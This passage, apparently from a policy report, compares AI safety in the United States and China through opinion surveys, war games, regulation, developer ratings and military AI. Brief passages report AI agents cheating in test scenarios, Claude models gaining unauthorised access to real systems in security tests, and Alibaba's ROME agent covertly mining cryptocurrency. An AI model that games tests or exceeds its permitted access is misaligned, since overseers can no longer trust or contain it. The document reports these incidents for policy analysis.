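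Across all seven countries, people chose a safety proposal about 56 percent of the time and an innovation proposal about 44 percent. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish confidently from chance. If Chinese people had no real preference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7 percent of the time.

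Lundgren and Tallberg's study provides the best survey evidence that people in autocracies put less weight on safety. China and India were the only autocracies in the study and showed the weakest preference for safety. Brazil and South Africa, democracies in the same World Bank income group as China, fell between them and the other democracies. But China and India also have large AI industries and fast-growing economies, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that their citizens care more about the growth that technology brings. Two countries are too few to tell these explanations apart.

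A country's position in the AI race also seems to matter. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international to national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. On this question, people in the two leading AI powers resemble each other more than they resemble people in countries that share their type of government.

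Simple ratings are less reliable than forced choices. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needs regulation, Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any other group, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.40 for Americans. But in the Melbourne study, 63 percent of Chinese respondents thought regulation was needed, below the global average of 70 percent. Differences in how people use the scale may partly explain this, since Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to every proposal in the experiment, including the ones that other people disliked.

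### Income, growth and fear of answering frankly

People in emerging economies are more optimistic about AI than people in advanced ones. In the Melbourne study, 50 percent of people in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 38 percent in advanced economies. Most of the advanced economies are democracies, so an effect of income can easily be mistaken for an effect of regime type.

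Singapore is a rich electoral autocracy, and its respondents answered much like Norway's. In Singapore, 47 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 45 percent in Norway, and 52 percent thought safeguards were enough, compared with 51 percent. The wealthy Gulf states are a counterexample, since 68 percent of respondents in both Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were satisfied with safeguards. However, the Emirati sample was 68 percent male and mostly under 45, and younger people tend to trust AI more.

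Optimism can also change quickly while the political system stays the same. In Brazil, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 44 percent in 2024. That 27-point drop is not much smaller than the 34-point gap between China and the United States. China was the only one of 17 countries where people became less worried about AI over the same period.

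The Chinese sample was also more urban than the country as a whole, and 76 percent of respondents had a university degree. The differences between countries remained after Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, but an online survey can still miss many poorer and rural people.

Some people may also hide their real opinions. Political scientists test for this with a list experiment. People in one group see a few harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the government. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which individuals do. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China for *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019) and found support for the regime about 25 percentage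 points lower than when they asked people directly.

People probably have less reason to lie about whether AI is useful than about whether the government is doing its job. The question about safeguards comes closer to judging the government, and its answers differ most by regime type. More than 60 percent of respondents were satisfied with safeguards in only six of the 47 countries, and five of those (China, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt) are autocracies. Even if Chinese satisfaction were overstated by 25 points, the true figure would be 44 percent, well above the American 29. The satisfaction may also have a real basis, since 49 percent of the Chinese sample knew of rules on AI in their country, compared with 17 percent worldwide.

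### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

In the race models, a leader who is more afraid of losing will accept more danger. If the public reacts the same way, politicians who describe AI as a race could weaken support for safety measures.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found weaker effects in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They surveyed 2,000 American adults and gave some of them a nationalist message about staying ahead, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. The messages did little to change support for spending more on military AI or for cooperating with China, and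 many people favoured both.

The results may differ because Horowitz asked about a particular weapon that an enemy might use, whereas Zhang and Dafoe asked about broader policies. Both experiments predate the current race, and neither asked about slowing down frontier AI.

In a more recent poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, nearly four in five Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others (*Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, 2025). Yet 80 percent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if this slowed development, and only 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. This was an ordinary survey question, so it can't show whether these views would hold after months of speeches about losing to China.

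No published experiment appears to have given the same message about an AI race to people in a democracy and people in an autocracy. The claim that one public would give up safety more readily than the other when told of a rival is therefore untested.

There is even less evidence about officials. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed only American national security professionals, and there seems to be no comparable published survey of Chinese officials or officers, who would have strong reasons not to answer frankly.

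### Playing out the race

In a simulation game, people play leaders who have to make choices under pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one called Intelligence Rising, which the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions averaged four to five hours. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. They could compete for researchers, data and computing power, steal from one another or negotiate agreements.

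The games usually turned into races. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Players stole models or technical secrets in nearly every game, and a losing side sometimes used military force to stop its rival from deploying its system. Cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it on companies, through nationalisation in China or partnerships with industry in the United States. Even then, teams found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

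The facilitators found the players' Chinese government "generally more consistent and rational with respect to efforts to mitigate risk" than their American one. They attributed much of the difference to American elections, which disrupted long-term plans, especially when power passed to the right. Selectorate theory predicts the opposite, and the result points to a problem for democracies, since a ten-year safety policy in the United States has to survive at least two presidential elections.

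But the games are weak evidence about how the Chinese government would behave. Some of the difference probably comes from the game itself. An American player may have to switch to playing a president from the other party halfway through, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say even American participants found difficult, while the Chinese player can carry on as before. The game is also partly meant to teach people about catastrophic risk, so players have good reason to take the danger seriously. The findings rest on three facilitators' memories rather than a count of the players' decisions.

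A player also faces none of the pressures that might make a real ruler reckless, such as the threat of prison if they lose. The player running China doesn't have to depend on provincial officials who hide accidents to protect their careers, or wonder whether a warning from scientists is true. The games can show what a player thinks a sensible Chinese leader would do, but most theories of why autocracies might be dangerous are about why their leaders wouldn't act sensibly.

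The players' choices are better evidence about races in general than about regime type. Teams representing both kinds of government ended up racing even though the players knew about the dangers, and agreements were hard to keep whichever regimes signed them.

### Whether public opinion reaches policy

Americans' views on AI safety seem to have little effect on their government's policy. In a survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 41 percent of Americans feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 27 percent feared that it would go too far. The first group was larger in all 50 states. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, matches public preferences less well than the European or Chinese approach, even among Americans.

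In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with policy on 1,779 questions. After accounting for the wishes of the wealthy and of organised interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most questions, so the public often gets what it wants anyway. The two groups may differ in emphasis on AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than everyone else did. A government that listens mainly to them would accept more risk than its voters want.

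Chinese officials respond to some public demands too. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request. Officials were considerably more likely to reply when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher authorities. Claiming to be a loyal Communist Party member did not make a reply more likely.

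Protest has also stopped hazardous projects in China. In August 2016 thousands of people in Lianyungang, an eastern port, marched against a possible plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and the city suspended the plan within days. Those protesters knew where the plant might go and feared for their own families. Protest against AI is harder to organise, because an accident could harm people far from the laboratory and nobody knows in advance who they would be.

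## Frontier AI in the United States and China

Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no death tolls or inquiries to compare. The evidence consists of government rules, published safety tests, and disclosures by companies and their staff. China has stricter rules than the United States, but they mostly deal with risks other than accidents.

### What China regulates

Since August 2023, companies have had to assess most generative AI services and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public. The official standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, starting with content that offends "core socialist values", followed by risks such as discrimination and violations of trade secrets and privacy. Testers draw questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must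 be acceptable. Loss of control is not one of the 31 risks. The rules also exempt systems that a company only develops or uses internally, although a model that nobody could control would probably first appear inside a company.

These rules fit Drexel and Kelley's claim that Beijing regulates AI mainly to protect the regime. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China describes how officials have written political requirements into technical standards for generative AI.

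Other binding rules deal with everyday harms. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and the government has since banned AI partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety and advises companies on it. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law promises better monitoring of AI risks but gives developers no new duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

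Chinese courts may have more effect on accident risk. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a new opinion from the Supreme People's Court on who pays when AI causes harm. A company that provides AI software is liable only if it was at fault, but it must take more care the more independently the software acts. The standard for robots is stricter. Victims can sue only after the harm has happened, so liability offers little protection against a catastrophe.

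### Chinese guidance on loss of control

China addresses the risk of losing control of AI mainly through voluntary guidance. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The first version, in 2024, mentioned that AI might one day try to seize control from humans. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its five principles and warned that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

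TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps that principle and warns that self-improving AI could make the technology develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also calls promoting innovation the "first priority". The state news agency Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), reports that the internet regulator guided the drafting, so the framework probably reflects official thinking and not just the worries of a few scientists.

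Chinese officials don't seem to think loss of control is likely soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority for this reason. Policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the race formula, a low estimate of the danger leads even a cautious government to go ahead. But official concern may be growing. A September 2026 issue of *AI Safety in China* reported that the AI regulator had flagged the risk.

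The China AI Safety and Development Association has prominent members but little power. Chinese institutions launched it at a Paris summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Its leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Its founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could threaten humanity. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in October 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. It mostly represents China in international discussions.

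The government does have a working testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, translated a CAICT report on earlier tests, which found high risks in some models, but CAICT withheld the names of most of them. This resembles the confidential reviews that may have made Chinese reactors safer. The companies can learn from the results, but customers can't use them to avoid the worst models.

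### American policy since 2025

Federal AI policy loosened in 2025. President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

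States have therefore written the main American laws on AI accidents. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects staff who report dangers and, unlike China's rules, covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. New York passed a similar law that requires reports within 72 hours. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

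The federal government can still act quickly without an AI safety law. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the company to suspend it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The government cited national security and seems to have been concerned about misuse rather than accidents.

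In September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. In early October, Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies' boards will also carry out reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

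None of this is law, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in Trump's cabinet, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), so the government's demands could change.

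Proposals in Congress vary widely in strictness. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Anthropic circulated a milder draft, which Politico published in October. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Neither has become law.

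### Rules without a leading company

The European Union regulates accident risk more thoroughly than the United States or China. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover since August 2026. American and Chinese companies have to comply if they offer their models in the EU.

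The EU's members are democracies and are cautious about AI, but this is weak evidence that democracy causes caution. They have little chance of winning the race, so they give up less by adopting strict rules. The Future of Life Institute also gave its lowest score to Mistral, Europe's leading AI company.

### Comparing developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on evidence available up to June 2026. One of the seven, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The scores follow the American university scale, where 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

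| Developer | Home country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, with an American owner | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F |
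| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

No company did well on "existential safety," which means having a credible plan to prevent a disaster that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about 1.0. The gap between the best and worst American companies is about twice as large. Judging a developer's safety by its nationality alone could therefore easily lead to a wrong guess, since the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba both scored above the American company xAI.

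The scores also depend heavily on how much companies publish. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide that had one. A company could test carefully in private and still get an F. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) did give some credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as incident reporting.

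Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results for their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 had a safety result for that particular model, and that only nine of those results were available by launch. The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they are, because many of the 857 must have been small or specialised. There is no matching count for American companies.

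Chinese companies have also been slow to keep their promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them signed safety commitments closely resembling those that developers around the world had made at a summit in Seoul. The next month, Singer (2025), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, saw a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. But nine months later, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, while compliance elsewhere was patchy.

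More Chinese companies began publishing safety work in late 2026. Thorbecke (2026) lists several examples in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of frontier risks, and Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of its latest model. DeepSeek paid for tests of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two organizations agreed on the fee beforehand. DeepSeek bought this independent evaluation shortly before the White House set its deadline for American companies to hire auditors.

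American models behave very differently from one another. Gray Swan, an American security start-up, measured how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheated in 25 test scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Two Google models had rates of 8.0 and 62.8 percent. Cheating in a test harms nobody, but it is the same kind of failure as when the boat crashed into buoys to collect points, and it could become dangerous in an agent with more power. The political system can't explain these differences, because the companies all operate under the same one and the rates differ widely even within Google.

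Chinese and American companies differ more clearly in how they release models. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems that anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous. The US government's CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any downloadable model when it came out. Chinese developers reply that security teams can inspect and adapt open models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They also have a commercial reason, since giving models away helps a company that is behind win users. But Z.ai released its next model in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed.

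### What has come to light

Accountability arguments imply that insiders in a democracy will reveal dangers that an autocracy would hide. American insiders have revealed a good deal in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. In September, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

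Companies also disclosed failures themselves. On 9 September Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems four times during security tests. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) repeated this in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so Chinese readers can learn about at least American AI accidents.

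American openness has limits. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic gave METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster. METR also concluded that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Unlike the public after Windscale in 1957, readers know that information was withheld, but they can't check METR's conclusion. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company.

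It is less clear whether these disclosures changed anyone's behavior. The White House accord, which includes outside audits, came in the same month that Coxon's resignation drew public attention to AI risk. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump dismissed the critics as "very negative forces" and said their scenarios would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not take the lead on regulating AI safety. In Bhopal, too, warnings reached newspapers and politicians, but nobody who received them was willing to act.

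Something comparable once surfaced in China. Around the start of 2026, researchers working with Alibaba published *Let It Flow*, a technical report on an AI agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* describes how the agent, during training and without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the activity. The researchers disclosed the incident in a paper for other engineers rather than in a complaint about their employer.

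Public criticism of an employer is riskier in China. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at any of the three Chinese companies it rated, and there seems to be no Chinese equivalent of Coxon's resignation or the July letter. Chinese technology workers did organise in 2019, when they used GitHub, an American code-sharing website, to protest against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Several Chinese companies' web browsers blocked the page, but the protest became widely known, and in 2021 the Supreme People's Court declared such schedules illegal. But accusing a national champion of endangering the public would be more sensitive than complaining about long hours.

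Chinese officials may learn of an accident before American ones do. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and an AI system that broke into other computers could qualify. California allows 15 days to report an incident unless lives are in danger. But California's law requires yearly public summaries of incidents, while Chinese officials can keep the reports secret. China's response would then depend largely on what local officials told Beijing, as it did in Wuhan in 2019.

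Outsiders can also find some faults without help from insiders. Anyone with enough computing power can test a Chinese model that is free to download, and CAISI does so. In one respect, foreigners can examine these models more closely than closed American ones. But they can't see what happened while a company was training its model, or test a model it hasn't released.

### "China will not slow down"

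Competition with China is now the main argument in Washington against slowing AI down. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Johnson wanted guardrails but warned that losing the lead would threaten national security. Trump also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter from the think tank behind the poll on safety rules.

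Supporters of a slowdown use the argument too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed one in September, but wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing the American lead. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some had made these pledges conditional on what competitors did. The race models predict this behavior, which in this case occurred among companies in a democracy.

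The Chinese government rejects the argument and the slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered Amodei's proposal by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese state media called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that concern about China was leading American policy to neglect safety, and that AI governance should not lock in one country's existing advantages.

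Xin's last point is hard to dismiss, because Amodei's offer would leave China permanently behind, and any country in that position would have reason to refuse. In Roussel and colleagues' model, there are conditions under which equal states could both agree to pause but a state that is behind would keep racing. China's refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether an autocracy would accept a fairer deal. The governments and companies that cite the refusal haven't offered a fairer deal. The leading American companies now support the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop together under terms that everyone can verify.

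The American lead may also be too small for the United States to slow down much without losing it. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But Chinese companies are short of computing power. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese practitioners judged Huawei's AI chips to be about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and they still trained their leading models mostly on foreign hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. If the United States could cut off that access, it could slow China down whether or not Beijing agreed.

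The risk of losing to China is a much stronger argument against a long pause than against ordinary safety rules. A company can test a model before release, report accidents and protect whistleblowers without stopping its research. China already requires companies to assess and register public AI services before launch, and its developers have still narrowed the gap with American ones. Their progress is evidence against the claim by some American politicians that any regulation will hand victory to China.

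### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China started preparing an AI dialogue in May 2026 and held its first session in September. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that they discussed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

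Xi visited the White House days later. SCSP reports that the governments agreed to hold another session by November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither agreed to slow AI development. Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In its account, China called for the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" and always keep AI under human control. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any. Thorbecke, who had hoped for more, thought the one specific point, on military decisions, set the lowest imaginable bar. That same week, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*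 (2026).

Xi sounded more cautious than Trump in all these exchanges. But a leader gives up nothing by calling for cooperation that his rival is certain to refuse, and a country that is behind benefits from rules that restrain the one ahead. A Chinese law that made companies delay a dangerous model would be better evidence of Xi's views. Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, and how that legislation treats loss of control will show how seriously they take the risk.

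The incident channel could be useful even without trust. If an AI system in one country started attacking computers in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But each government would have to find out what its own companies had done and then admit it. China was late to report SARS to the world, and the Soviet Union hid Chernobyl for almost three days. The United States would have to pass on information that companies may not want to give even to their own government.

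### Who decides

In both countries, private companies decide how much to test a model and when to release it. At OpenAI, executives can overrule the safety advisory group. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the company's leaders agreeing. The leaders of these companies answer to owners and investors rather than voters. A company that causes a disaster bears only part of the harm, so it may accept more risk than the public would, as in Gan's model of competing laboratories.

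Chinese companies make these choices too. The Chinese AI leaders who spoke to the Asia Society reported no government pressure to stop giving their models away, even while Beijing was considering export restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised all three Chinese companies for "complete passivity" in leaving the most serious dangers to the government. Leaving them to the government would be sensible if it had strict rules on loss of control, but it has only guidance. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, produced the most detailed Chinese plan for managing frontier risks in 2025, while private companies with stronger commercial incentives had published nothing like it.

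A comparison of American and Chinese AI is therefore partly a comparison of companies with different budgets, customers and positions in the race. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are rich and ahead, and they score best. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, which are Chinese, American and French respectively, have been trying to catch up, and all three got an F.

Regime type matters more for what happens if a government decides that a company has gone too far. China's leaders could order a laboratory to stop without passing a law or defending the order in court, as they showed in 2020 when they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The American government stopped Fable 5 within days too, but in the United States a company can sue, lobby Congress and appeal to the public. Beijing's power would make it easier to prevent an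 accident that officials saw coming, but they would have no reason to use it if they thought the danger remote. American companies' freedom makes it more likely that someone would warn officials of the danger.

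## Military AI

Armed forces have already killed people by mistake with automated systems. The political scientist Michael Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human decisions. Most of the early ones were ship and base defences that shot down missiles faster than a person could react.

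### Soldiers who refuse orders

Horowitz argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2016 that autocracies may want autonomous weapons more than democracies do, because soldiers sometimes disobey a dictator. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead Chinese troops against protesters in Beijing, and a military court jailed him. Machines would let a few loyal people control a large force. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, makes a similar argument from selectorate theory. A ruler who can automate repression no longer has to buy the loyalty of a large police force or militia. Democracies also have a reason to want these weapons, since voters dislike losing soldiers.

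Deliberate repression is misuse rather than an accident, but Horowitz's argument also matters for accidents. Soldiers who can refuse orders can also notice mistakes, as Stanislav Petrov did during the 1983 false alarm, so a ruler who replaces people because they might be disloyal also loses their judgement.

The opposing argument is that autocrats distrust what they can't control. Soviet leaders kept nuclear warheads away from their own commanders, and a machine that makes its own decisions could also surprise a ruler, who would have to trust the engineers who program it. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the Chinese military's centralised decision-making may make it harder to use AI systems that advise commanders.

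The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different decisions. A ruler might use machines to guard a border but refuse to let them decide when to start a war. The Soviet Perimeter system was a partial exception. Soviet leaders built it because they feared that an enemy's first strike would prevent them from retaliating. Horowitz and two colleagues argued in 2019 that countries with this fear are more likely to adopt risky kinds of autonomy. The fear depends on a country's weapons and enemies, so a democracy could have it too.

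### What Chinese military writers fear

The best evidence on China comes from two analyses of Chinese defence experts' writing on AI by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that many of these experts worried that untrustworthy military AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or attack their own side. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles and found that some experts feared escalation as far as nuclear war.

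These writers don't sound reckless, but they don't decide what the military buys. Researchers also have a reason to stress unsolved problems, because solving them takes money. *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the American analyst Josh Baughman found that China wants to be first, or a close second, to use generative AI on the battlefield.

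The Chinese experts also worried about the military's weak standards and its testing and evaluation. This suggests a risk of incompetence more than recklessness, because commanders who can't test a weapon properly may not know how dangerous it is.

China's official position is that humans should stay in control of military AI. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such weapons. A Chinese paper of December 2021 also called for human control. China has published no detailed rules on how it approves autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't check whether it follows these principles.

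### The Pentagon chooses speed

A public US defence department directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

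In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum telling the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't quite do what their operators intend. Few official documents in any country accept accident risk so openly. Leaders who greatly fear losing behave this way in the race models. However, the memorandum covers everything from office software to weapons, and it did not abolish the 2023 directive.

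It also told officials to write contracts that allowed any lawful use of AI, which brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the weapons partly because of the risk of accidents, since it thought current models were too unreliable. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that the government had violated due process and the First Amendment, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. A California judge blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington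 refused in April to suspend a related designation.

A Chinese company could hardly have fought its government this way, but Anthropic's refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon. OpenAI agreed to a deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement, saying it included safeguards of its own. The military also kept using Claude in Iran.

### Ukraine, Russia and Israel

The war has given Russia and Ukraine the same reason to automate their drones, although Russia has a personalist ruler and Ukraine has an elected president. Each side jams the other's radio signals, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Both have therefore developed drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen.

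Israel's war in Gaza provides stronger evidence that officials in a democracy may knowingly accept errors. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, yet officers often spent only about 20 seconds reviewing each one, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied that a machine chose its targets and said analysts checked each one independently.

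### Accidents before modern AI

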